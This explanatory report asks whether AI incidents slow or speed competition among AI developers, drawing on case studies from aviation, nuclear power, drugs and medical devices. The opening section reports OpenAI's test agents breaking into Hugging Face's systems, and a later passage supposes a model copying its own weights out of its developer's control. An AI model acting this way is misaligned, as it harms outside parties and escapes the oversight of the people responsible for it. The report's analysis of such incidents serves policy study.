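# Do AI incidents slow or speed up the race to deploy?

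## What it means for an incident to slow or speed a race

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) compete to release stronger systems first. When one of those systems fails publicly, its maker has to stop, repair the fault or press on, and each rival has to decide whether to change its own plans. Many people who worry about AI hope that such failures will slow the competition, but there are also reasons to expect them to speed it up.

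Events in 2026 could support either view. In July, the American developer OpenAI was testing AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instruction) when they broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training. On 3 September, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as better than the most advanced models of its rival Anthropic (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models the same week (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

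An incident can affect the firm that had it differently from the race as a whole. OpenAI stopped and accepted a delay, but about six weeks after the break-in became public, four developers released new models within days of each other. A firm may lose months while the race continues without it, or it may resume quickly while its frightened rivals hold back.

### The terms

In this report, an incident is an event in which a system causes harm or acts outside its permitted limits, in testing or in use. This definition is broader than that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions many governments use. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) counts an event as an incident only if it directly or indirectly harms health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates legal rights, or damages property, communities or the environment.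 The OECD calls dangers that have not yet caused harm "AI hazards". That distinction is useful for counting injuries but less useful for studying competition, because a model that escapes its test environment and hurts nobody can still lead its maker to stop.

Deployment means making a system available to customers or the public. A prototype failure is an incident that occurs before a system's full commercial release, while its maker is still testing it or offering it only on limited trial. A firm whose prototype fails has few customers to compensate and nothing to recall, but its product earns little or nothing until it ships, so every week of repair delays all the income the firm expected from it.

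A race is competition in which arriving earlier than rivals brings a large extra reward. Being late is therefore a disadvantage in itself, whereas in an ordinary market a firm can come second with a better or cheaper product and do well. President Trump expressed the extreme version of this view in September 2026, when he rejected calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", a remark quoted by the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Nobody knows whether AI offers a prize like that. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes a nearer prize, the market dominance that Anthropic and OpenAI are each trying to establish before they sell shares to the public. Belief in either prize is enough to make a month's delay look harmful to the people deciding on it.

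A unilateral pause is a halt in training, testing or release by one developer while its rivals continue. A joint slowdown is a limit on the pace of development that binds all the leading developers. It is also called "pacing the frontier", which the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability appear, in one country or across the world. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), adds that pacing means taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm it, rather than halting training. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies made a more cautious appeal. According to the think tank IFP, they asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, but left open when to use that capacity.

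A warning shot is an incident short of catastrophe that observers expect to make people act on a larger danger. Writers on AI risk define the phrase differently. *Preparing for a warning shot* uses it for any public display of misalignment (a system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) that does not threaten human survival. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* calls a warning shot "convincing" only if more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. That test is useful in some ways, but it builds the response into the definition, so an event people ignored could never count as convincing. Since it is uncertain whether people will respond, it is safer to allow that a warning shot can fail to prompt action.

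### News of danger and news of power

An incident may lead people to believe that a technology is dangerous, because it is harder to control than its makers thought and more likely to bring lawsuits, regulation or something much worse. That belief favours caution. The incident may also show that the technology is powerful, which raises the reward for being first. A chatbot that gives a customer the wrong opening hours reveals only a defect, but an agent that breaks into another company's computers also reveals a skill that armies, security firms and competitors would like to have.

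More alarming incidents tend to show more clearly that a model is both capable and misaligned. A commenter on *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* thinks that catching a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make it up) out of its developer's control would be an adequate warning, because it would show both impressive technical ability and clear misalignment. Someone at a rival laboratory might be more interested in the ability.

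*Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that an event works as a warning shot only if it is vivid, sudden and unexpected, people blame AI for it, and it provokes hostility to further AI development rather than enthusiasm. Several of the paper's candidate events seem unlikely to meet the last condition. Commanders who watch AI speed up the choice of targets see a large gain and no obvious drawback, and if a foreign army caught up, they would want to regain the lead. After a cyberattack on a power grid or pipeline, the paper predicts, much of the anger would lead to spending on AI for defence. Anthropic publicly made a similar argument in 2025 when it disrupted a hacking campaign that used its own model, saying that the abilities that help attackers also make the model crucial to defenders.

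These are judgements about plausible cases, with little measurement behind them, and the paper has a stake in them because it argues for halting frontier development immediately, without governments waiting for a disaster first. Its requirement of surprise is still useful for thinking about firms, because news changes a decision only if it changes a belief. A laboratory that already expected its agents to misbehave learns little when a competitor's agents do, however shocked the public may be.

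An incident's effect also depends a lot on whom people blame. Amodei observed that the Hugging Face break-in is easy to dismiss, partly because nobody was hurt and partly because it looks like one company's failure. He argued that every leading developer should act as if it had happened to them. If rivals instead blame carelessness at OpenAI, only OpenAI will take the break-in as a warning, but any competitor can still learn from it what agents can now do. In that case, an incident could restrain the firm that had it and encourage everyone else.

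The two kinds of news are just as hard to separate when developers issue the warnings themselves. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei as saying, "Warning about risks is not in our commercial interest." Alberto reviewed reactions to Amodei's later essay, including the view that it was a marketing ploy ahead of a share sale. A warning may be entirely sincere and still partly promotional in effect, because calling a product dangerously capable also means calling it capable.

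### What the firm and its rivals can do

After an incident, the firm responsible has four choices. It can abandon the product or leave the field. It can pause some or all of the work until it understands what went wrong. It can fix the fault, add safeguards and release the product as soon as the fix is ready. Or it can accelerate, because it needs to catch up or because the incident has convinced it that its goal is closer than it thought.

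In practice, firms mix these. A pause may cover only one activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued throughout. A pause may also turn out to be the first stage of repair and release. Outsiders can seldom tell at the time, and the firm may not have decided yet.

When one firm becomes more cautious, a rival can do the same, carry on as before, or take advantage by launching earlier or courting that firm's customers. From outside, the last two can look identical. The launches that surrounded GPT-6 Astra in early September might have been aimed at a weakened competitor or planned since spring, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which.

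An incident's effect on the race depends on the combined responses to it. If one of several evenly matched firms pauses and the others continue, another firm takes the lead and the most capable models arrive about when they would have anyway. If the firm that pauses is far ahead, its pause alone is enough to delay those models, at least until another firm catches up.

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual explanation of why rivals do not copy the caution. In the original story, the police question two suspects separately and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and end up worse off than if they had both kept silent. On this account, two AI developers face the same problem. Going ahead wins the lead if the rival slows down, while slowing down when the rival goes ahead loses the lead and leaves most of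 the danger in place. So both go ahead and accept a risk they would have preferred to avoid together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the idea to the July appeal, whose signatories at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any laboratory from slowing alone.

An incident that shows AI is dangerous makes a race in which every firm hurries look worse to all of them, but it does not automatically free them from this trap, because one firm's restraint may still achieve very little. It changes a firm's incentives mainly when the firm expects to bear the damage itself, through lawsuits or lost customers. An incident that shows AI is powerful raises the reward for going ahead while others hesitate.

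The prisoner's dilemma may not be the right description. The legal-affairs publication Lawfare quotes a market-leading AI company as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, the company would instead take advantage of the others' restraint. If the company means what it wrote, the obstacle is trust, and the race is what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each player is willing to hold back if the rest do. A frightening incident might be enough to produce a joint slowdown in an assurance game, whereas players in a prisoner's dilemma would need someone to enforce the agreement. However, the promise requires nothing of the company while nobody else has paused, and Lawfare's contributor argues that uncertainty about competition law already discourages laboratories from working together on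 safety. Amodei's plan fits either description, since Anthropic admitted outside evaluators on its own but the plan leaves limits on the rate of progress for companies to agree together.

### Measuring a change of pace

Five things can show whether an incident changed the pace: the time between releases, what training developers halted and for how long, the resources they moved to safety, the firms that left or entered, and any new binding rules. These mean little on their own because AI development was already changing quickly before any given incident. An incident's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

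Comparing a developer's pace before and after an incident can be very misleading, because AI development has been accelerating quickly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the research group's index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in November 2026 from internal data that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The estimate is loose; Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives its range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Suppose a developer's pace was going to double over a year, but an incident cut the new pace by a quarter. The developer would still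 finish the year moving one and a half times as fast as it began, so in a before-and-after comparison the incident would appear to have sped it up.

Comparing the affected firm with its rivals can also mislead, because the rivals heard the same news. The comparison will hide the incident's effect if they slowed down too, and exaggerate it if they rushed to take advantage. The firm's own earlier plans are a better guide, but they are seldom public.

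Time between releases is the easiest measure of a race's speed to take, but it can mislead. GPT-6 Astra came just under two months after OpenAI's previous family of models (Tom's Hardware, *GPT 6 Astra*, 2026), which does not suggest a slowdown. Yet according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI had fallen behind the pace of its rivals, and Fried reported that the company had held the model back for extra safety testing. Releases also differ in how much they improve on earlier models, and nobody measures this well. For example, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours, but the margin ran from 5 hours to 66 (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). A developer could keep to its timetable with small updates while holding back a more important model.

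How much a training halt slows a firm depends on how long it lasts, how much of the firm's training stops, and whether a postponed run would otherwise have started on time. Pauses are rare enough that one closely following an incident was probably at least partly caused by it. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* called OpenAI's pause an unusual step for a company that had been speeding up its vetting of new models. But OpenAI also cited early evidence that Astra itself might be dangerously good at hacking, so some of the delay might have happened without the break-in.

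Figures for resources moved to safety are scarce and hard to compare. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports Anthropic's calculation that 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. OpenAI's figure has a different base: it said its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Anthropic's week ended just before OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the break-in, so a later figure on the same basis would show whether a rival's incident had changed Anthropic's safety share. Any rise in that share would still have to be considered alongside total computing power, because a developer that doubles its total can devote more to both safety and speed.

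Firms enter and leave the race for many reasons. A developer that quits after an incident may have been failing already, most commonly from lack of money, which has to be ruled out first. Its engineers may also take their work to a competitor. Similarly, investors who back a new laboratory after a dramatic incident may be responding to what it showed about the technology's power, or they may have agreed terms months before.

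New binding rules are laws and orders that a developer cannot drop when they become inconvenient, which excludes voluntary pledges and a company's own safety policies. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* already cited several state laws that require companies to describe and publish their safety practices. A statute passed that autumn might therefore result from the break-in or from a bill drafted well before it. Comparing the text and its support before and after July would show which one it was.

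## Airliners and nuclear reactors after visible failures, 1952 to 2020

AI incidents are so recent that companies still hold much of the evidence about them privately. More is public about older failures in aviation and nuclear power. After the worst of these, official inquiries published what the manufacturers had known and who had decided to carry on, and later sales show how rival manufacturers fared.

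### The Comet and its American rivals

The British firm de Havilland began designing the Comet in 1946, hoping to improve on the propeller airliners then in use. On 2 May 1952 the Comet became the first jet to carry passengers on a scheduled service, flying for the state airline British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC). It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice the usual height, so its cabin had to hold in roughly 50% more pressure than those of other airliners.

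Every flight pressurises and depressurises an airliner's cabin. This repeated loading can eventually crack metal that would easily survive the same load once, a process called fatigue. When engineers began to worry about fatigue in cabins, de Havilland pressurised a test section 18,000 times, until it cracked at the corner of a window. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), no Comet had then made more than about 800 pressurised flights, and the company took the result as proof of an ample safety margin.

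On 10 January 1954, a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. BOAC immediately suspended its Comet services without being ordered to. A committee of engineers from the airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board, which advised the government on airworthiness, listed everything that might have gone wrong and thought fire was the most likely cause. The 18,000 test pressurisations had persuaded de Havilland's designers that the cabin was sound. Nobody could identify the fault, so the engineers made many modifications to cover every cause they could imagine. The government's safety advisers acknowledged that the cause was still unknown but wrote that "everything humanly possible has been done". Flights resumed on 23 March, while the front of the cabin was still on the seabed. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

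This time the minister withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. Government engineers put a complete Comet in a tank and repeatedly pumped water into the cabin to imitate flights. The cabin burst after 3,060 flights, 1,230 real and the rest simulated. The aircraft lost at Elba and Naples had made 1,290 and 900 flights. De Havilland had overestimated the cabin's life because it had earlier subjected its test section to twice the normal pressure. That permanently stretched the metal where the stress was highest, which relieved the stress and made the section last longer than any cabin in service. The court published these findings in February 1955 and blamed nobody, because it found that the company had followed what was then good practice.

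The Comet fleet was grounded in January and repaired, but the pause failed because it ended once engineers had run out of possible causes to investigate, before they had found the actual one. The grounding was losing BOAC money and hurting Britain's prestige, so everyone had reason to hurry, although the court found no sign that anyone had knowingly taken an unnecessary risk.

The second grounding lasted four years. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* concludes that the Comet's loss of its certificate opened the market to other manufacturers. Airlines cancelled their orders for the next version, and the Comet returned only in 1958, as the larger Comet 4. Boeing's 707 began flying passengers in the same month as the Comet 4, and Douglas's DC-8 followed in 1959.

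The dates don't fit well with the idea that the American firms rushed to fill the gap. Boeing had committed to a jet prototype in 1952, and it first flew in July 1954, only weeks after the tank test. Both firms had time to learn from the British findings, and Douglas, which announced the DC-8 in June 1955, could use them from the start. De Havilland's chief test pilot, John Cunningham, recalled that people from Boeing and Douglas had told him privately that the same thing would have happened to them. Not every improvement came from the Comet. The FAA contrasts the Comet, whose designers relied on parts lasting for a calculated safe life, with the 707, whose structure could carry the load by another route if a part cracked. Britain changed its rules in 1956 to require a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests.

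The Comet might have lost to the 707 even without the crashes, because the 707 was bigger, faster and cheaper to run. Even BOAC agreed to buy some 707s in 1956. But Pan American, the leading American international airline, had ordered a longer-range Comet before the crashes, so de Havilland probably lost much of its lead because of the grounding. Western airlines then had no jets in passenger service for more than four years. The rivals trailing de Havilland seem to have kept roughly to their existing timetables.

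### The DC-10's cargo door

The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 and the Lockheed TriStar were three-engined airliners of similar size, aimed at the same airlines. An encyclopedia article, *DC-10 Case*, describes a market with room for only two makers of wide-bodied jets. Boeing already held one place with its 747, so either McDonnell Douglas or Lockheed would have to withdraw at a heavy loss. Their contest was closer to a race, in this report's sense, than most commercial contests.

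The DC-10's cargo doors opened outwards, so air pressure pushed them outwards and only the latches kept them shut. The hold and the passenger cabin above it were both pressurised. If a door came off, the hold would lose pressure and the air in the cabin would push the cabin floor down. The cables that controlled the tail ran through that floor.

In May 1970, before the DC-10 had flown, a cargo door blew open during a pressure test on the ground and part of the cabin floor collapsed. The failure cost little and harmed no one, and it exposed the whole sequence that would later destroy an aircraft. McDonnell Douglas added a small vent to each door, which should have stayed open and kept the aircraft from pressurising unless the door was properly locked, but the company did not protect the floor or move the control cables. The DC-10 first flew that August and entered service a year later, about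 eight months ahead of the TriStar, which the bankruptcy of its engine supplier, Rolls-Royce, had delayed.

A linkage connected the vent to the ground crew's handle and to the pins that were supposed to lock the latches, but the linkage could bend. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later found that about 120 pounds of force on the handle would close the vent and stow the handle with the pins still out of place.

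Three airlines had also reported that the electric motors sometimes failed to close the latches fully in ordinary service. On 30 May 1972, McDonnell Douglas issued a service bulletin recommending that airlines install thicker wiring. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report. American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA near Windsor* (1973) reproduces the stated reason, which was that crews were having to work the latches by hand, delaying flights. Compliance was optional, and American Airlines had not yet acted on the bulletin.

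Thirteen days later, a baggage handler in Detroit had trouble closing the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 and forced the handle down with his knee. The latches were not fully closed, but the cockpit warning light probably went out as usual. At about 11,750 feet, near Windsor, Ontario, the door blew off and part of the floor collapsed. The crew lost the rudder, most of their elevator control and control of the tail engine, but still landed the plane. Of the 67 people aboard, 11 had minor injuries.

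By now the cause was fairly clear, and the FAA could require a repair by issuing an airworthiness directive, a public and legally binding order. RealClearHistory's *Design Disaster That Doomed Turkish Air 981* (2019) reports that the agency's western regional office had begun preparing one. Then FAA head John Shaffer spoke to the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division, and they agreed that a far-reaching directive was unnecessary. The company would deal with the door through service bulletins instead.

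*DC-10 Case* calls this a "gentleman's agreement" and attributes it to the FAA's dual duty to promote aviation and keep it safe. A directive would have advertised the fault and helped Lockheed. This account of Shaffer's motives is an inference, but his letters confirm what he did. On 6 July the NTSB recommended that the FAA require two changes: a door whose handle and vent could not close unless the pins were engaged, and vents between the cabin and the hold, so that the floor would survive if a door failed. Shaffer replied the next day that airlines were checking the doors every 100 flying hours and would make the changes in the bulletins within 300 hours. He added that complete venting might not be feasible. He offered to consider the recommendations further but ordered nothing.

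Meanwhile, Dan Applegate, who directed engineering on the project at Convair, the subcontractor that built the doors, had written a memo to his managers. He reminded them of the 1970 ground test and argued that the repairs under discussion were inadequate. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster*, he expected the fault to destroy aircraft during the DC-10's service life of 20 years or more. Convair never sent the warning on. *DC-10 Case* attributes this to a contract clause that required Convair to object to the design at the design stage or pay for later changes itself. Design News says instead that the managers assumed McDonnell Douglas must already know. Both explanations may well be true, but either way the contract made a late warning expensive for Convair, the firm best placed to give one.

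The aircraft that Turkish Airlines later bought left the production line about three months after the bulletins came out. The factory's records showed all the door changes as complete, but a critical one was missing. On 3 March 1974, about ten minutes after taking off from Paris, the plane lost its rear cargo door. The floor collapsed, the crew lost control, and all 346 people aboard died.

The same fault had occurred over Windsor in 1972, and 67 people survived. BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, attributes the difference to the load on the floor, which was light over Windsor and heavy over Paris. Survival at Windsor was therefore little evidence that the design could tolerate an open door. According to the official conclusions, reproduced in the Accidents Investigation Branch's *Conclusions TC-JAV* (2008), all the risks had been evident since Windsor and no effective correction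 had followed.

FAA officials conceded part of this within weeks. The US State Department's *Visit of FAA DC-10 Experts* (1974), a cable from the embassy in Ankara, records them telling Turkish officials that in retrospect the door changes should have been compulsory. Critics of the agreement believe the factory would have taken a directive more seriously. Perhaps it would have, but whoever signed off a missing part under a bulletin might have done the same under a directive. The stronger criticism concerns the vents the NTSB had asked for, which would have let the floor survive the loss of a door and so protected the passengers even if the lock parts were installed incorrectly.

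After the 1974 DC-10 crash near Paris, the FAA made the door changes compulsory, and in 1975 it required better floor protection in wide-bodied jets, including Boeing's and Lockheed's. McDonnell Douglas had avoided falling behind its competitors in 1970 and again in 1972, and it outsold Lockheed despite the crash that followed. It built 446 DC-10s, including military tankers, while Lockheed built 250 TriStars and gave up making airliners in the 1980s. A competitor looking only at sales could have concluded that avoiding delay was worth the safety risk.

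### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Competition worked differently in nuclear power. The companies that ran American reactors were mostly regional monopolies, so they did not take customers from one another. The companies that built the reactors, including Westinghouse, General Electric and Babcock & Wilcox, competed with one another and with coal. Westinghouse and General Electric led the market, and Babcock & Wilcox had supplied the plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

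On 28 March 1979, a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar accident had begun in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, in Ohio, but the operators there caught it in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. As in Applegate's case, the company had not acted on an engineer's warning, though there was much less of a race in the nuclear industry.

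The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released very little radiation, but some 140,000 people left the area, as The Option Space recounts in an essay on historical warning shots. Utilities cancelled many planned reactors between 1980 and 1984, and American regulators approved no new ones until 2012. The accident was only part of the reason. Utilities had been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had forecast. New safety rules after the accident then made reactors an even worse investment. The cancellations also hit Westinghouse and General Electric, although neither had built the reactor that failed. In this case, an incident at one firm slowed its rivals too, because customers stopped buying the technology.

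The utilities responded by founding and funding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to police one another. It set operating standards, sent inspectors to every plant and compared the results across members. Chief executives saw how their plants ranked, which made a poor rating embarrassing among the people whose opinion they cared about. INPO also passed on news of small failures, so that every operator with similar equipment would learn of an episode like the one at Davis-Besse.

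This arrangement depended on two conditions that airliner makers lacked: each utility believed that another accident anywhere might close its own plants, and none lost business when a neighbour became safer. INPO is therefore good evidence that companies can cooperate when they fear being shut down by one another's accidents, but much weaker evidence that they can when they compete for customers.

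Three Mile Island produced no treaty. The harm had stayed inside the United States, whose own regulator could fix the faults. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, fallout spread over much of Europe, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation. Within five months, governments agreed on two binding conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One obliges states to warn others of an accident that might affect them, and the other provides for emergency help. Plant operators around the world later formed their own association on INPO's model.

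The Option Space compares these accidents with other crises and suggests that an international agreement is more likely when the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests align, a workable solution is ready, and an institution already exists that can bring governments together and draft a text. After Chernobyl, the IAEA had the necessary experts and lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Without the agency, the essay argues, states would first have had to agree on a forum that both sides in the Cold War trusted.

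The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, bears more directly on competition. Scientists proposed in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals were destroying ozone, and the industry successfully resisted regulation for a decade. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 created urgency, but by then the American manufacturer DuPont had developed profitable substitutes, so it switched from opposing regulation to supporting it. The alarm over the hole might have achieved much less if a leading producer had still expected to lose from a ban.

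Other disasters led to weaker international responses. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, yet it led only to a non-binding action plan. COVID-19 led to a treaty in 2025, but the negotiations took more than three years, the United States stayed out, and the treaty has no direct means of enforcement. Governments already had the World Health Organization to work through. They also disputed where the virus came from and had strong reasons to secure vaccines for their own citizens first.

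These comparisons are useful as a list of obstacles, and the essay presents them as a rough guide rather than a way to predict outcomes. The conditions overlap, and the cases are ones that people already cite as famous successes or failures. Fukushima doesn't fit the scheme well, since the IAEA already existed and nobody disputed the cause. One likely explanation for the weaker legal response is that the response to Chernobyl had already closed the most obvious gaps in the law. It also matters that the 1986 conventions called for countries to warn and help their neighbours, which puts them at almost no competitive disadvantage. Neither convention limited how many reactors a state could build, or how fast.

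### The 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul airliner with new engines that burned about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft to replace its own 737, which would have taken most of a decade. In July 2011, American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer for years, ordered 260 Airbus jets. It also agreed to take 100 Boeing 737s with new engines, a model Boeing had not yet decided to build. Boeing's board approved the model, the 737 MAX, the next month.

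The new engines were larger, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wing, which made the nose tend to rise in some conditions. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that automatically pushed the nose down. During development the company made MCAS much more powerful but left it dependent on a single sensor at a time. It also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 crews to the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. Competition from the A320neo therefore affected both the schedule and what Boeing was willing to tell pilots.

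On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor reading had repeatedly triggered MCAS. Investigators suspected MCAS within days. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive on how crews should respond, but it did not ground the aircraft. Boeing expected to have a software change ready within months. In December the FAA estimated internally that, without a fix, the fault could cause as many as 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency judged that the instructions to pilots made the risk acceptable in the meantime.

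On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day, Europe the day after, and the FAA on 13 March. Boeing had expected to finish the software change in months, but it took much longer once regulators re-examined the whole flight control system. The FAA did not let the MAX fly again until November 2020.

Airbus gained less from those 20 months than one might expect, because it had already filled its A320neo production slots for years ahead. It delivered 863 aircraft in 2019, while Boeing's deliveries fell from 806 to 380, but an airline that cancelled a MAX would have had to join the back of a long queue and retrain its pilots. A few switched, while the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent for 200 MAXs when they were still grounded. The longer-term gain was probably in new products. Airbus launched a long-range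 version of its largest short-haul jet in June 2019, and in January 2020 Boeing, short of money and attention, put aside its plans for a new aircraft in the same part of the market. The pandemic then sharply reduced demand for both companies' aircraft, so it is hard to say how much of Airbus's later lead came from the crashes.

### Who could stop the product, and who shared the blame

None of the three airliner manufacturers stopped its own product before somebody else did. BOAC suspended the Comet, and a minister later withdrew its certificate. Foreign regulators grounded the MAX while Boeing was still defending it. After Windsor, the FAA could have required a repair to the DC-10 but chose not to, and no airline or foreign government stepped in. Having the power to stop a product mattered less than being willing to use it while the manufacturer was racing its competitors.

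In these cases, knowing the cause of a failure more often gave people a reason to carry on than to stop. BOAC decided to suspend its Comet services as soon as it heard about the crash at Elba, when nobody knew the cause. After Windsor, engineers could point to a particular door, and after Lion Air, to a particular piece of software. Repairs were on the way, so it seemed reasonable to keep flying in the meantime, but both repairs were too narrow or too late. A safe return to service does depend on knowing the cause, as the Comet's premature return showed, but it is dangerous to treat a diagnosis as a completed repair.

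Rivals restrained themselves only when the public blamed them too. Passengers did not hold Boeing responsible for the Comet or Airbus for the MAX, so neither company had much reason to slow down. The new floor rules of 1975 did apply to the DC-10's competitors, but only because a regulator imposed them. American utilities all suffered for Three Mile Island, and they built a lasting system of mutual inspection. But they were also not competing for customers, so we cannot tell from their case whether shared blame or the lack of competition made the difference.

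Four chosen cases cannot show how often an incident helps or hurts a competitor. People remember these because hundreds died or a whole industry stalled. A list drawn from memory leaves out manufacturers that found a fault in testing and quietly took the time to fix it, as well as those that pressed on and suffered no consequences. Estimating the rate requires data on many crashes and recalls, including the forgettable ones.

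## Measured evidence on how firms respond to a rival's failure

Drug and medical device projects often fail, and American rules put many of those failures on public record. Economists have used the records to compare thousands of projects, including obscure ones. They find that rivals pull back after some failures and speed up after others.

### When a competitor's drug fails

Several companies often test similar drugs at the same time. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) examines what a company does with its own drug when a competitor gives up on one. The data cover 10,639 phase II projects between 1997 and 2014, each a drug aimed at a particular disease. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works in patients, and about 16% of the projects that enter it end in approval. A phase II failure is the closest thing economists have measured to a prototype failure in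 AI, although many of the failed drugs were ineffective rather than harmful.

A competitor's failure gives a company reasons both to drop a project and to continue it. Roughly, a company should continue if *pV − c* is more than it could earn by spending the money elsewhere, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of success, and *c* is the cost. The failure may lower *p*, because a similar idea has just failed, and raise *V*, because there will be one fewer competing product. Suppose a drug has a 20% chance of earning $1 billion, so its expected value is $200 million before costs. If the failure cuts that chance to 14% and raises the potential earnings to $1.2 billion, the expected value falls to $168 million. But if the competitor's drug worked in an unrelated way, the chance stays at 20% and the expected value rises to $240 million.

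To separate the two effects, Krieger sorted competing drugs by the disease they treat and by their mechanism, meaning the molecule in the body that a drug acts on and what the drug does to it. The study compared projects in the about six months after a competitor's failure with projects of the same age, aimed at the same disease, that had no recent news of such a failure. If the failed drug shared both the mechanism and the disease with a company's own drug, the company became 109% more likely to abandon its project. If it shared only the mechanism, the increase was 17%. If it shared only the disease, there was no change on average.

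In 2018, for example, Incyte's cancer drug epacadostat failed. NewLink Genetics stopped a skin cancer trial of a drug with the same mechanism, citing Incyte's failure. Bristol-Myers Squibb closed three trials of another such drug, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

Some companies did respond to the prospect of a bigger market. When few others were working on a disease, a company was less likely to give up on its own drug after a competing drug with a different mechanism failed. This makes sense because losing one of two competitors changes likely profits far more than losing one of twenty.

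A company's own test results also mattered. Companies whose drugs had already reached phase III, the final and largest trials, showed no reaction to a competitor's failure in phase II. Being ahead did not have this effect by itself, since within phase II, companies that had started earlier reacted at least as strongly as those that had started later.

Two drugs with the same mechanism might fail at about the same time for the same reason, without either company learning from the other. Krieger checked for this by looking only at projects too young to have finished their own trials, and found much the same response. A more serious limitation for the study of races is that the data show only whether a company quit, not whether one that continued sped up or redesigned its trial.

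The 109% increase is also from a low base. It raised an average project's chance of ending in any given quarter from 1.2% to about 2.5%. Most companies that learned a closely related drug had failed were still testing their own six months later. Krieger estimates that if companies had never learned of such failures, they would have abandoned only about 5% fewer projects overall.

### Recalls and lawsuits over medical devices

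A recall involves a product customers already use, so a competitor may be able to win those customers. *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response* (Ball, Macher and Stern, 2019) matched US medical device recalls from 2003 to 2015 with the dates when firms submitted new devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The study counted the recalls in the two years before each submission and controlled for lasting differences between firms and between products, and for changes from year to year.

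A firm submitted a new device that closely resembled an existing one about every 160 days on average. When its competitors' recalls were one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation in the data), the next submission came 42 days sooner. When the firm's own recalls were one standard deviation higher, it came 75 days later, presumably because engineers who might have worked on the next device were busy repairing the last one.

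These figures are not settled. A later version of the study, *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, estimates that a firm's delay after a single recall of its own is up to 43 days, while the earlier draft estimated 197 days for a recall of the same product. The later version finds that competitors speed up by a little over two weeks, and only if they sell a broad range of devices or are publicly traded. Both effects have the same direction as in the earlier draft, but the estimated response from rivals is much smaller.

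Device makers probably respond differently from drug companies because a recall usually exposes a fault in one manufacturer's version of a product that has worked for years. The fault gives a competitor little reason to doubt its own version, and hospitals may need a replacement. Ball and colleagues found that firms responded fastest when a product had few makers, which also suggests that the firms were pursuing an opening in the market.

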